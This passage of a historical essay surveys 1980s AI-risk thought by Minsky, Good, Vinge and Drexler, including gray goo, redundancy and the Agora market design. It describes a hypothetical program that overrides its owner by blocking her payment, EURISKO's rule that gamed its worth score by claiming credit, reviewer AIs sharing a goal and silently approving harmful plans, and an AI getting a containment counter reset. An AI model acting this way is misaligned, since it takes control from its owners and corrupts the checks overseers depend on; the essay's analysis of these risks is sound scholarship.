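Minsky described the error as trying to escape "the responsibility of understanding how our wishes will be realized". This fits poorly with the pleasure he had expressed shortly before at no longer having to understand the details of computer code. He did not say which details an owner can safely ignore. His own example of walking suggests that an owner could not attend to them all, and he offered no other remedy in the afterword.

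Minsky wrote that the "ultimate risk" comes when people build goal-achieving programs that make themselves more and more powerful. He expected people to be tempted to do this for the power, but also to save themselves the effort of working out their own desires. He suggested that anyone offered three wishes by a genie would begin with "Tell me, please, what is it that I want the most!" He warned that "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough to make such powerful machines put their own goals first.

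Minsky didn't explain why so small a slip would be enough, but the factory suggests how it could be. The owner is tired of being asked questions, so she lets the program improve itself and decide what she would want. Its programmers told it to prevent losses but forgot to make an exception for losses the owner chooses to bear. At first this is only a nuisance. She decides to pay for a school for apprentices, the program objects, and she overrules it.

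Two years later the program has redesigned itself several times, judging each new version by how well it prevented losses. A version that deferred to the owner would have scored worse, so the omission survived every redesign. The program has also taken charge of the bank accounts, and this time the payment for the school does not go through. The owner cannot point to an earlier statement of her wishes, because she left that to the program as well. Nobody told the program to disobey her. The programmers left out one exception, and nobody could have predicted from the size of that mistake how much harm it would eventually do.

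Minsky needs an accident that leaves a program's abilities intact but points them in the wrong direction. Most programming mistakes make a program worse at its job, so such accidents may be only a small share of all mistakes. But they probably make up a larger share of the mistakes that reach customers, because testing is much better at finding programs that fail than programs that succeed at slightly the wrong thing.

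A better objection is that Minsky had no such program to examine and took his examples from fiction. Besides the Mailman, he mentioned *With Folded Hands*, *Colossus* and HAL, Arthur C. Clarke's shipboard computer, which considers people inadequate to the mission they proposed. These stories show what he had in mind, but a novelist can make a machine go wrong whenever the plot requires it. They do illustrate that a machine can override people while pursuing a purpose that sounds benevolent, as the Mailman does on Erythrina's account.

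### The printed afterword and the online versions

Minsky later revised the afterword, and the online version, Minsky (1984), *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, differs from the one in the book. It discusses the choice of means before self-deception, and it adds the sentence "Our goals themselves are ambiguous", which makes the self-deception argument harder to misread. Its Mailman "evolves new ambitions", while the Mailman in the book has motives of its own. This change moves the afterword further from Vinge's plot, in which the Mailman keeps the job it was built for.

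Another online text, Minsky's *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, looks like a working draft. It gives some passages twice in different wordings, and the sentence saying that the Mailman "simply has ambitious has motives of its very own" seems half-edited.

Sources also disagree about when he wrote it. Muehlhauser, in *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s*, dates the original to 1983, but the evidence in the book favors 1984. The copyright notice is from that year, and according to a note on the contributors, Minsky wrote the essay especially for this edition, which Bluejay Books printed in November. Minsky also credits the Macintosh with bringing icons into the mainstream, and Apple launched the Macintosh in January 1984. Both online texts are dated October 1, 1984. Minsky may have started a draft in 1983, but he must have finished the printed essay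 in 1984.

### Good's plan to ask the machine

Two years before Minsky wrote about the genie, Good had seriously considered making much the same wish. In "Ethical Machines" (1982), which *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, he observed that philosophers had worked on their problems for 2,500 years and were nowhere near solving them. Instead of solving them before designing an adequate ethical machine, he thought people might produce an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it. He stopped well short of recommending this, saying only that it "cannot be ruled out".

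The plan looks circular for the same reason as Good's earlier hope that a docile machine would tell people how to control it. People would ask the machine because they do not know what ethics requires, but they could rely on its answer only if they had already given it suitable goals.

One reply is that the machine needs much less than a complete ethics at the start. Plenty of people answer truthfully without any theory of ethics, and a machine that only answers questions might be easier to design than one that knows right from wrong. If this works, it breaks the circle. Good did not solve the remaining engineering problem of how to make a machine honest and passive when it is cleverer than the people testing it. His own story of the machine that recommends its operators shows how much a machine could do by giving advice.

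Checking the machine's reasoning before acting on it might also help, but this is hard to do in ethics. Checking an argument is often easier than discovering it, as with a mathematical proof, but philosophers have examined one another's arguments for those same 2,500 years without agreeing on which are sound. A very clever machine could also presumably write a persuasive argument for a false conclusion.

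Good's proposal does not distinguish ethical reasoning from the motivation to act on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) later separated the two in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*. He argued that a superintelligence could easily do ethics better than people can, so far as ethics is a matter of thinking well, but that its designers would still choose its original motivations. A machine asked Good's question might therefore describe flawlessly what it ought to do and have no inclination to do it, unless someone had supplied that inclination beforehand.

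### Vinge's essay in Omni

In January 1983 the magazine Omni ran a one-page opinion piece by Vinge. He argued that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that human history would then reach a "singularity", after which the world would be beyond our understanding. The blog post *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (Socrates, 2012) identifies this piece as the first use of the word in its present technological sense. Vinge, in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, calls it only "My first in-print fling at the Singularity."

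The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it can mean a point at which a function becomes infinite. Vinge's image was the center of a black hole. Long Now's *What If the Singularity Does Not Happen* (2007), an introduction to one of his later talks, also credits him with that comparison. He told Kelly that if people ever make machines as smart as themselves, it is a small step to suppose that they will soon make, or cause to be made, machines smarter than any human. This is a shortened version of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, to which Vinge added the claim that nobody can predict what comes after it.

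This warning is weaker than it sounds because it includes only the claim that machines will surpass us, not the other three. If nothing beyond the singularity is knowable, nobody can know whether the machines will harm people. *True Names* also suggests that Vinge's claim of unknowability is too strong. Pollack and the agents could not predict the Mailman's moves, but anyone who had read the NSA's design for it might have guessed that it would try to control the network.

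### Delegation instead of rivalry

Vinge told Kelly that the closest analogy to the arrival of smarter machines was the rise of humans within the animal kingdom. Butler had made a similar comparison in 1863 with his mechanical kingdom of life, and Čapek's robots fight humanity for the Earth. In each case people lose their place to a competitor. Erythrina makes the same assumption when she takes the Mailman for the scout of an imperial alien race, but she eventually finds that it is a security program somebody forgot to delete.

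Minsky's argument does not depend on a competitor either. It starts with a person who wants something done but would rather not go into the details. Wiener had described part of this danger in his bottle factory example, but a better instruction would have saved the manufacturer there. Minsky doubted that people would have a better instruction to give. He also thought they would willingly leave more to the machines as the machines improved, because working out what one wants is hard and handing it over is convenient.

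Over thirty years, the government in *True Names* has gradually moved its decisions into programs that allocate resources, suggest legislation and outline military strategy. The Mailman could take these over by editing them, without having to defeat anybody. Officials might never have noticed, except that a few departments of the Federal Screw Standards Commission still kept their main records on paper, and these did not match the computer records. Investigators found tampering in about thirty percent of the decision programs they could check directly.

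## 1986: Drexler sets thinking machines beside self-replicating machines

Two years after Marvin Minsky described how people might hand too much over to their machines, K. Eric Drexler returned to the older picture of machines as competitors. He opened chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation* by naming replicating assemblers and thinking machines as threats to people and to life on Earth. He thought machines would probably surpass us within a few decades, and that our future would be "both exciting and short" unless we learned to live with them safely. He set aside the effects on trade and work because they would hardly matter if nobody was left alive or free.

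In his foreword to the book, Minsky also discussed the two technologies together. He thought nanotechnology could change our material lives more than metals or electricity had, and that only language and writing had changed how we think as much as AI might. He called the book technically sound but warned that looking far ahead is like building a "very tall and slender tower of reasoning". He did not repeat his 1984 warning about careless design.

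### One argument, made twice

Drexler made nearly the same argument about molecules and about minds. He argued that evolution works with the parts it already has, so every living thing still depends on DNA, RNA and ribosomes. Engineers can choose better parts and build machines that could do what living things do, but better.

Drexler argued that assemblers will be able to build everything ribosomes can and more, so replicators made with assemblers will be able to do everything life can and more. He saw this as an obvious threat to "otters, people, cacti, and ferns". Inedible artificial leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of 1986 could crowd out real plants. Tough artificial bacteria that live on almost anything could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. People who followed nanotechnology already called this the gray goo problem. Drexler wrote that the replicators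 need be neither gray nor gooey, but he thought the name emphasized that something could wipe out all life and still be less interesting than crabgrass.

Drexler expected AI systems to run the patterns of human thought faster than any brain can, because electronic parts are better suited to thinking. If these systems also worked together as people do, they could out-think whole societies as well as individuals. Since knowledge and power each bring more of the other, the systems might accumulate enough of both to displace us. He added that winning would not make them better than us, except at competing.

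Drexler supported the replicator argument by pointing out that early transistor computers soon beat the best vacuum-tube machines because transistors were better devices. But transistors won because customers bought them, whereas a replicator loose in a field would have to find food, survive the weather and copy itself without a repairman. Being able to do more things than a bacterium would not necessarily make it better at surviving and reproducing there. The comparison is a good reason to think that engineers could eventually design a superior competitor, but a weaker reason to think that an early one would win.

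### Thirty-six doublings

The replicators' speed comes from a calculation in chapter 4, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints. Drexler pointed out that a fast enzyme handles almost a million molecules a second, and assumed that an assembler could place a million atoms a second. He estimated that a complete replicator would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, including about a million for each arm and about 100 million for a simple computer, and raised the total to a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, the replicator would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as long as bacteria take in good conditions.

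Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so a replicator that copies itself every 1,000 seconds would make 36 copies in that time if it did all the copying. But every copy also makes copies, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. After 36 doublings it reaches 2<sup>36</sup>, or 68,719,476,736, which Drexler rounded to "over 68 billion".

If their atoms weigh as much as carbon atoms on average, all those replicators together would weigh only about 1.4 milligrams, as much as a coarse grain of sand. Eight hours later they would weigh a ton, and about twenty hours after that they would outweigh the Earth. These times agree with Drexler's estimates of less than a day to reach a ton and less than two days to outweigh the Earth.

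He imagined the replicators floating in a bottle of suitable chemicals and said that the chemicals would run out long before any of this happened. Outside the bottle, replicators would also have to find their materials and break them down. Those in the middle of a clump would have nothing left to use, so only the ones at the edge could keep copying themselves. Bacteria double about as fast, and they have not buried the planet in billions of years. The calculation shows how quickly replicators could become abundant when somebody feeds them, which would matter to a factory owner or an army. To eat the biosphere in days, they would also have to be tough and able to digest nearly everything, which the calculation does not establish.

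According to Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler later explained that the book aimed to estimate a boundary between what seems likely to be possible and what does not. The calculation fits this aim well, since he assumes generous margins and concludes that neither a replicator's size nor its speed rules out rapid growth.

Drexler had no comparable figure for AI. He expected thinking machines to work about a million times faster than brains, partly because electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals. But you can work out how long a job takes from the speed only if you also know the size of the job. A replicator has to place a billion atoms, but nobody in 1986 could say how much work it would take an AI to design a better AI. A machine a million times faster than human engineers would need about nine hours if the job took them a thousand years, and a thousand years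 if it took them a billion. Replication also has an obvious unit, one replicator becoming two, while nobody had a way to tell when one AI was twice as good as another.

### An accident and a citizen

Drexler drew different conclusions from the two threats. He wrote that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers". He said we need to find ways to live with thinking machines and to make them "law-abiding citizens".

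A replicator has no aims. It follows its instructions until it runs out of supplies or breaks, and it does harm only if somebody designs it badly, lets it out or uses it as a weapon. Designers can therefore make it safer by leaving abilities out. Drexler suggested building in a counter that stops it after a fixed number of copies, or making it depend on a synthetic "vitamin" that exists only in the laboratory. To stop replicators from evolving, he also suggested having them carry spare copies of their instructions and repair any that changed. He noted that most computer programs fail when altered at random, so computer-controlled replicators would probably fail too.

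Drexler thought simple replicators would be fairly easy to contain because they would have no intelligence and no designer would equip them to escape. That reasoning would not apply to an intelligent machine, which might find out about the counter and ask somebody to reset it.

Drexler's sealed assembler laboratory shows how containing replicators differs from containing an AI. The laboratory is a thumb-sized device that lets anyone experiment safely with replicators, even voracious ones. Its work space is no wider than a human hair. Layers of sensors and a shell of diamond composite surround it, along with a demolition charge that burns almost as hot as the surface of the Sun if anything breaks through. The laboratory lets information out but not objects. This works well for replicators, because a description of a replicator is harmless in itself and people can review a design before they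 build it. But an AI could do harm through information alone. The machine I. J. Good described in 1970 gained control by giving its operators good advice, and Drexler's laboratory would not block such advice.

Drexler thought it would be much harder to prevent people from stealing and abusing assemblers than to make assemblers harmless, because it would be a game against "intelligent opponents". An AI with goals its makers did not share would also be an intelligent opponent.

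Calling a machine a citizen implies that it has aims of its own. By contrast, John McCarthy argued in 1976 that machines would have motives like ours only if people took great trouble to provide them. Drexler's comparison also raises the question of who would enforce the law. Citizens obey the law partly because the police are stronger than they are. Human police would not be stronger than machines able to out-think a whole society, so other machines would have to do the policing, as Drexler proposed.

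Even a law-abiding AI could displace people. A supermarket can put every grocer in a town out of business without breaking a law, and AI systems that out-earned people could buy the land and energy that people need to live. To prevent this, people would need suitable laws as well as obedient machines.

### Why would their goals conflict with ours?

Drexler wrote that advanced AI systems might displace us "depending on their natures and their goals". He didn't say which goals would lead to this or how a machine might come to have them. He relied on a general point about evolution, and twice called a threat obvious from an evolutionary point of view.

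This works for replicators. If an artificial plant and a real one need the same sunlight, they compete for it, although neither has a goal. It works less well for AI, because Drexler did not say what the machines and people would compete for. What evolution favors also depends on what does the selecting, as Drexler showed later in the same chapter by comparing dogs with states. Dogs have evolved largely to please people, because for thousands of years people have decided which dogs live and breed. States have had to survive by using people as leaders, police and soldiers, and people have much less power over their states than over their dogs.

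As long as people choose which AI programs to keep and copy, they should expect systems more like dogs than like states, though Drexler did not consider this question. Samuel Butler also thought that people keep the machines that serve them best, but he expected that humans would end up as the domesticated ones.

Drexler's own material contains some answers to this. An army selects the programs that win, and these may not be the ones that are pleasant to live with. He also expected machines to eventually take over from people in developing new designs, after which people would no longer do the selecting. An evolutionary argument for conflict could start from either point. Drexler wrote only that it "might" happen if we fail to prepare properly.

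Drexler argued that machines will surpass us, but he thought people could probably avoid the rest. Edward Fredkin had been much more pessimistic.

Minsky gave a better reason for conflict a few years later. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a technical report about getting useful work out of superintelligent systems safely, Drexler (2015) recalled a conversation from around 1990, when Minsky was chairing his doctoral committee. Minsky remarked that an infant learns language as a subgoal of getting a drink of water. Similarly, a machine trying to play perfect chess might adopt the subgoal of turning the universe's resources into computers.

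There are far too many possible games for any ordinary computer to examine, so the chess machine always has a use for more computing, and people are made of matter it could use. Its goal therefore conflicts with human survival even if the machine doesn't evolve, compete with anyone or seek power for its own sake. Chapter 11 doesn't explain how a harmless final goal leads to this conflict.

### A state that no longer needs its people

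After describing the threats from machines, Drexler warned that the idea of a machine acting on its own is so strange that it might distract people from what governments could do with machines that obey. He wrote that states have "excelled at slaughter and oppression," and he expected them to play the main part in developing molecular technology and AI. He noted that military money already supported research in both.

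The most obvious use of replicating assemblers is in war. A state that had them could build a large arsenal in days or release programmable germs. Drexler thought replicators could be more potent than nuclear weapons, because devastating the Earth with bombs takes a lot of special hardware and rare isotopes, while a single speck made of ordinary elements might be enough to destroy all life.

He also worried about what states could do at home. Even a ruthless police force has no use for a nuclear bomb, but it has many uses for tiny surveillance devices and AI systems that understand speech. With enough of these, a government could listen to everybody without employing half the population to do it. With molecular machines designed to repair cells, it could tranquilize or lobotomize its people instead.

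But a state equipped like this might not bother to control people at all. Drexler observed that states have needed people because state power rested on human labor. Most citizens work, raise workers or are growing up to be workers. Assemblers could take over making and moving things, and AI systems could replace engineers, administrators and even leaders. A state could then discard anyone, or in principle everyone, and still prosper.

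Drexler thought the outcome would depend on whether the state existed to serve the people or the people existed to serve the state. A democracy that no longer needed taxpayers or bureaucrats might be a pleasant place to live, but a totalitarian state in the same position might kill its people wholesale. Such states had already killed millions of their own citizens in the twentieth century, even though they needed workers and mass murder was difficult to organize. Drexler found grim consolation in the thought that a state able to enslave people biologically would probably kill them instead.

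This argument is stronger than the one about AI goals. It has a clear mechanism and historical precedents, and it works even if every machine does exactly what its owner says. The precedents are not a perfect fit, though, because the governments that killed millions still needed labor, and that need did not hold them back very much. Their need for soldiers and policemen, who can refuse orders or change sides, may have mattered more, and robots would remove that obstacle too.

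Drexler argued in effect that a state could discard everyone, including its rulers, even if no ruler wanted that, because nobody fully controls a state. Presidents complain that they lack power, officials follow rules, and voters curse the result. He thought of states as evolved systems with their own logic, and later in the chapter he compared governments to AI systems, "gross, sluggish, and befuddled" but superhuman in capability. If such a government replaced its last official with a program, the danger from states and the danger from AI would be the same.

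Drexler concluded that we must not let an oppressive state take the lead in the coming breakthroughs. But he also saw that trying to stop everyone else from developing assemblers would be dangerous. Only totalitarian policing of the whole world could stop them indefinitely, and he thought such policing by anything like a modern government would be roughly as dangerous as the assemblers it was meant to prevent.

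Drexler still worried about this decades later. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Drexler (2018) said people should focus more on human decision makers who use AI than on high-level AI systems acting for themselves. Asked whether large technology companies could get alignment right, he replied that he worried more about whether the organizations shared humanity's general goals.

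### AI as an accelerator

The two technologies also make each other more dangerous. Drexler expected people to design products for assemblers before the first assembler existed, which he called "design-ahead". Engineers who invent a new way of making things normally need years to work out what to make with it. But atoms are standard parts whose behavior physicists already understand, so people could test designs for assemblers in simulation. The owner of the first assembler might have a library of weapon designs ready to build on the day it worked.

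Automated engineering systems would help fill this library and develop the assembler itself. Such a system could contribute to a catastrophe just by making dangerous things quicker to design, even if it didn't resemble a person or have any views about how the world should be.

Drexler also expected AI systems to build better AI systems, which would allow "an explosion of capability with effects hard to anticipate". This is Good's intelligence explosion. Drexler raised it in his discussion of states, as a way for one government to surprise the others, since a country that reached it slightly earlier might expand its military power many times over before its rivals could respond. He did not discuss whether that government would still control the machines afterwards.

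The same accelerator is hard to use for defense. Drexler thought dangerous replicators would be far simpler to design than systems able to stop them, "just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system." So for a time, people would be able to build the replicators but not the defenses against them. He hoped to shorten that period with automated engineers that worked a million times faster than human ones. In one year, they could do a million years of engineering on a defense, which he called an active shield.

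But this means people would have to trust their AI systems before they were safe from replicators. If the automated engineers had goals of their own, the people relying on them for protection would be in serious danger, and they might not notice those goals because they would have a million years of design work to check.

Nanotechnology could speed up AI in return. Minsky imagined people assembling intelligent machines from trillions of tiny processors. In a talk published by Self-Aware Systems (2007), an AI research company, the speaker concluded that whichever technology arrived first, the other would probably follow within a few years. Nanotechnology would provide computers powerful enough for brute-force methods, such as modeling the human brain directly, and AI could solve the remaining problems of nanotechnology.

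This assumes that thinking is the main thing missing. An AI could quickly suggest ten thousand ways to build an assembler, but somebody would still have to try them in a laboratory, where the AI's speed would not speed up the chemical reactions. Simulation can replace some of the experiments if it is accurate, but checking its accuracy is one of the reasons for doing experiments.

### The threat that became famous

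Gray goo caught the public's attention much more than the chapter's argument about AI did. Fears that machines might multiply and displace living things were already old. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists writers who voiced them in every decade from the 1910s, and credits Drexler with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular-scale replicators. It also prefers a more dignified name for gray goo, "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the whole environment.

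In his letter for the 2006 edition, Drexler complained that popular culture had turned his idea into swarms of bug-like "nanobots" that would inevitably run amok. He blamed a misreading of the book, in which he had explained that sensibly designed replicators would need specially prepared materials and would be harmless. But he had also described omnivorous artificial bacteria that could reduce the biosphere to dust, and readers who took the scenario from the book mainly left out his reasons for thinking that people could avoid it.

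Drexler says the publicity did his program a lot of harm. Researchers who worked on coatings and small particles had adopted the word "nanotechnology", and they didn't want the public to associate them with monsters. The founders of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a multi-billion-dollar program that began in 2001, invited no speakers on molecular manufacturing and spent nothing on it. His account is one side of a bitter dispute, and funders could also have doubted the chemistry.

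The same letter has one sentence on machine intelligence, which says that revolutionary advances still awaited new ideas. In his 2018 talk, Drexler said that for years one could talk about nanotechnology but not advanced AI, and that by then the reverse was true.

### When Drexler began to worry

In a historical note to the 2015 report, Drexler wrote that his concerns about AI risk dated from when he began studying advanced molecular technologies, "ca. 1977". That would be nine years before the book and two years before Pamela McCorduck published Fredkin's warning.

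He wrote this about 38 years later and cited no letter or draft from the time. He was not trying to prove that he had the idea first. The date is approximate, and it appears in a short note to a report that he described as having no scholarly apparatus. Still, people often remember their early views as closer to their present ones than they were. He said the concerns centered on "long-term AI governance", which sounds more like a phrase from 2015 than from 1977. At the time, he may have worried about machines with their own goals, governments with powerful machines, or how quickly everything would change.

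The recollection is decent evidence that Drexler connected AI with molecular technology early on, since his 1986 book already connects the two closely and he probably did not work all that out in the year he published it. It is weak evidence for the exact year, and weaker still for what he thought. His online biography, *About the Author*, dates his work on molecular systems from his 1981 paper, but this need not conflict with the earlier date, because people often study a subject for years before they publish on it.

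Drexler's memory of the conversation with Minsky has slightly more support. In 2018 he again said that they had discussed AI safety around 1990, and that Minsky had urged him to write up the ideas but he had put it off. Both accounts come from Drexler, so the second shows only that he told the story consistently. But Minsky was still alive when the 2015 report appeared and could have corrected it. For 1977 there is no second participant to ask, so only a document from that time could confirm the date.

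## 1986: Drexler's proposals for AI systems that people could trust

Drexler thought engineers could make AI dependable the way they already make other things dependable when the parts sometimes fail, by using more parts than the job needs and having them check one another. He applied this idea to everything from the parts of one mind to whole AI systems, because he did not expect anyone to build a flawless thinking machine. But his first suggestion, in chapter 5 of *Engines of Creation*, was that the most useful AI need not resemble a person.

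### Engineering without a personality

In that chapter Drexler distinguished AI that does engineering from AI that behaves like a person. Alan Turing's 1950 test concerns the second kind. A machine passes if people who exchange typed messages with it cannot tell it from a human. A program could design excellent aircraft engines and still fail this test.

An engine-designing program has to propose a design, predict how the engine will run, compare the prediction with the requirements and try again. It doesn't have to want praise or fear being scrapped. Human engineers have such feelings, but people had them long before anyone built an engine. Evolution produced eyes and wings without a mind, and Drexler thought automated engineering might work "in a comparably mindless fashion".

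John McCarthy had said that humanlike motives would be hard to build. Drexler in effect added that people could get most of the economic benefit of AI without those motives. An engineering program that contains information only about metal and heat would also be bad at manipulating its owners, and they could study its designs before building anything.

But a program without personal motives, like Norbert Wiener's bottle factory or Marvin Minsky's chess machine, can still have a harmful goal. So Drexler's distinction is a good answer to people who expect machines to crave power as some humans do, but not to people who worry about a badly written specification. It is also hard to keep the program ignorant of people. An engineer making a car safer has to know how tired drivers behave, and so does a program doing the same job. Drexler's preference for systems that do tasks over systems that resemble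 people reappears in Comprehensive AI Services, which EA Forum's *Eric Drexler* lists as an approach to AI risk.

### The rule that took the credit

Drexler's best example of an inventive program without a personality was EURISKO, written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It used heuristics, rules of thumb for finding promising ideas. It also applied these rules to one another to make new rules, and kept the ones that seemed to help.

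In 1981 Lenat used EURISKO to enter a national tournament of a naval war game set in space. Each player designed a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits, then fought the other players. EURISKO simulated battles night after night and revised its fleet, while Lenat reviewed the results and threw out bad rules. Its large fleet of small, slow, heavily armed ships won. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a fleet that sank its own crippled ships so they would not slow down the rest. The organizers said they would end the tournament if Lenat came back, so he stopped competing. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit and EURISKO 40 percent, and said that neither could have won alone.

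An admiral with real crews would not have used that tactic, but crews did not count in the game. Wiener had warned about war games that leave out something a country cares about. The omission did no harm in this case because the fleet was imaginary.

Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, reported a stranger case. Every rule had a number for its worth, which went up when the rule helped to produce a valuable discovery. One rule that EURISKO had made soon reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat's group could not see why at first, but by watching the rule they found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program came up with a valuable idea. This was hard to prevent, because the rules could alter EURISKO's code, including any safeguard that Lenat put there. He finally moved a small core of the program to where the rules could not change it. Another rule concluded that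 all rules made by the machine were worthless and that EURISKO should delete them, and it was itself among the first deleted.

EURISKO's credit-taking rule is one of the few real examples of a misdirected program that anyone in the 1980s could point to. Minsky's afterword relied on novels and a genie. The case is small, and Lenat noticed the rule precisely because its score was so high, but nobody had to build in greed or cunning to produce it. EURISKO varied its rules and kept the ones with high scores, and taking credit was an easier way to score highly than making discoveries. This complicates Drexler's claim that "we should be able to evolve AI systems" that follow standards of truth and ethics, because evolving them also requires a score, and some programs will do well on it for the wrong reasons.

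### Five cables and some spares

Drexler's basic remedy for unreliable parts was redundancy, or using more parts than the job requires. He illustrated it in chapter 11 with a suspension bridge that needs five cables to stay up. Each cable has a 1-in-365 chance of breaking on any day. If the bridge has only five, it falls at the first break, after about 73 days on average.

With a sixth cable, and a crew that replaces any broken cable overnight, the bridge falls only if two cables break on the same day. Six cables make 15 pairs, and the chance that both cables in a particular pair break on a given day is 1 in 365 × 365, or 1 in 133,225. The daily chance of a fall is therefore about 15 in 133,225, and the bridge lasts about 24 years on average. With ten cables, six have to break on the same day. There are 210 ways to choose the six, each with a chance of 1 in 365<sup>6</sup>, so the bridge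 lasts about 30 billion years on average. The book gives lower figures, ten years for six cables and "over ten million" for ten, so it understates the benefit of redundancy. The web edition notes an error.

They assume, however, that one cable's breaking has nothing to do with another's. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance each day of an earthquake that snaps every cable at once. On average such an earthquake comes after a million days, or about 2,700 years, and the bridge cannot be expected to outlast that however many cables it has. The figures also assume that the repair crew never misses a broken cable. Here is the average life of the bridge under different assumptions:

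| Cables | Overnight repair | Overnight repair, with earthquakes | No repair or earthquakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73 days | 73 days | 73 days |
| 6 | 24 years | 24 years | 134 days |
| 8 | 700,000 years | 2,700 years | 232 days |
| 10 | 30 billion years | 2,700 years | 309 days |

Once there are earthquakes, the ninth and tenth cables together add only about ten years. Without repairs, even ten cables last less than a year, because the breaks add up.

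The repairs may be the harder condition for AI to meet. A snapped bridge cable is easy to see, but a program that represents its task wrongly can keep giving good answers until a case comes up where the error matters. By then, several other parts may have gone wrong too. EURISKO's credit-taking rule, though faulty, looked like one of the best rules in the program.

### Programs that fail together

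Drexler knew that copies of one design share its mistakes, so he argued that the components must be independent. He recommended design diversity, the use of several independently designed systems for one task. Algirdas Avizienis and his colleagues at UCLA had already tried this with software. They had different programmers write code to the same specification, ran the programs together and took the majority answer.

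In the year *Engines of Creation* appeared, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities worked separately to write 27 programs for the same missile-defense problem, and Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test cases. Most were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated. Some cases were hard for everybody, so different programmers made mistakes in the same places. A vote would still catch any mistake that only one program made, so diversity helped, but less than a calculation like the one for the cables would suggest.

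Suppose a company has three AI systems review every plan before anyone acts on it, and each misses one harmful plan in a hundred. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only one harmful plan in a million. But if one team designed all three, or trained them on the same examples, they may share a blind spot. If one harmful plan in a thousand falls into it, at least one in a thousand will get through, even if the company adds twenty more reviewers of the same kind. Buying the reviewers from different companies would help only if those companies had actually designed and trained them differently.

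The problem is worse if the systems share a goal that people don't. A reviewer that has the same goal as the planner has a reason to approve its plans and say nothing, whereas a cable gains nothing when another cable breaks. The chance of all the systems failing together then can't be calculated as if their failures were independent. The systems would have to be independent in their goals as well as in how they work, and Drexler gave no method for setting an AI's goals or finding out what they are.

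### A conscience, and a crowd of critics

Drexler wanted the same kind of checking inside a single AI system. He expected intelligence to depend on some mental parts that make shaky guesses and others that reject most of the bad ones. He wrote that parts which reject ideas for action on ethical grounds "correspond to what we call a conscience". An AI with many parts would have room for several consciences of different designs.

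Drexler drew on the work of William Kornfeld and Carl Hewitt of MIT, who had suggested that AI researchers model their programs on the scientific community. Science needs proposers, supporters and critics of ideas. Having more proposers produces good ideas more often, and having more critics makes bad ideas less likely to survive. Drexler thought AI systems could apply standards of truth and ethics more reliably than people do, since their speed would give them "more time for second thoughts". He concluded that people could probably make AI systems trustworthy, at least by human standards.

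But the extra speed also helps the proposers. If the conscience stops 99 out of every 100 harmful ideas and the rest of the mind comes up with five, the chance that at least one gets through is about 5 percent. If the rest of the mind thinks faster and comes up with 500, the chance is over 99 percent. This matters more because the system chooses the surviving idea that promises the best result, rather than choosing at random, and that idea often involves cheating.

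More critics would help, but they would also block good ideas. Ten critics who each wrongly reject one good idea in twenty would together block about 40 percent of the good ideas. An owner with a deadline would be tempted to turn off a few of the critics.

Scientific critics can also settle disagreements by experiment, which ethical critics can't do. Physicists who disagree about a material can break a sample of it, but no such test shows whether a plan is morally wrong. A mistaken conscience could therefore stay mistaken for a very long time, so its designers would need to give it roughly the right standards at the start. I. J. Good had hoped to leave that problem to the machine.

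### A market of simple programs

Drexler described one design with hardly any mind to give a conscience to. He called it an Agora system, after the Greek word for a marketplace. It would consist of many separate programs that sell one another services for money. Most would be simple specialists. For example, one might suggest a design change and another might analyze it. Because many people would write the programs and many machines would run them, Drexler expected the system to be "diverse, robust, and hard for any group to seize and abuse".

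Drexler developed the idea with Mark Miller, a computer scientist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. Miller and Drexler (1988) pointed out in *Markets and Computation* that all computation involves goals, resources and actions, so economics applies to it. Prices let people who know only their own business coordinate their decisions across a whole economy, and the two men thought prices could do the same for programs. Each program would own its data. Other programs could not change that data directly and would have to request what they needed, usually for a payment.

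The companion paper *Incentive Engineering* (1988), by Drexler and Miller, describes programs that bid for processor time, so an urgent job can get ahead by paying more. The programs also negotiate for storage, which helps with the old problem of removing unused data. Two pieces of dead data that refer only to each other can both look as if they are still in use, and they are especially hard to clear away when they sit on machines whose owners do not trust each other. In a market, they can be deleted if nobody pays to keep them.

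Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, compared biological ecosystems, markets and EURISKO as ways to evolve programs more capable than those people can design directly. They favored what they called a direct market. According to the notes in authority-delegation-garden-patch's *Miller & Drexler (1988) Comparative Ecology*, successful programs in this market would buy processing power for themselves and make altered copies, which would avoid the parasites that troubled EURISKO. This seems plausible, because a rule that only adds its name to other rules' discoveries would have nothing to sell.

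Human markets still have parasites. A building inspector paid by the builder has a reason to approve the building, and the same conflict of interest would arise if a program that designs things paid the program that checks its designs. The buyer of the finished design would have to pay the checker instead, and would need some way to tell whether the checker was careful or merely reassuring.

Which programs survive also depends on who the customers are. While people buy most of the services, programs that please people will prosper. But the programs in a direct market also buy from one another. If they come to do most of the buying, survival will depend mainly on suiting other programs, even if no single program has strong goals of its own. The programs would then evolve more like Drexler's states than like his dogs, and if no group can seize control of the system, there may be no group able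 to stop it.

This weakens the Agora as a safety measure, though it doesn't refute the 1988 papers, which are mainly about how to share out computing resources. Simple parts are easier to inspect than a large mind, but people can know that each part is harmless without knowing what the parts will do together. A program that designs pumps, one that breeds microbes and one that finds the cheapest supplier could each do its job properly and together provide somebody with a weapon.

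### The leading force and its shields

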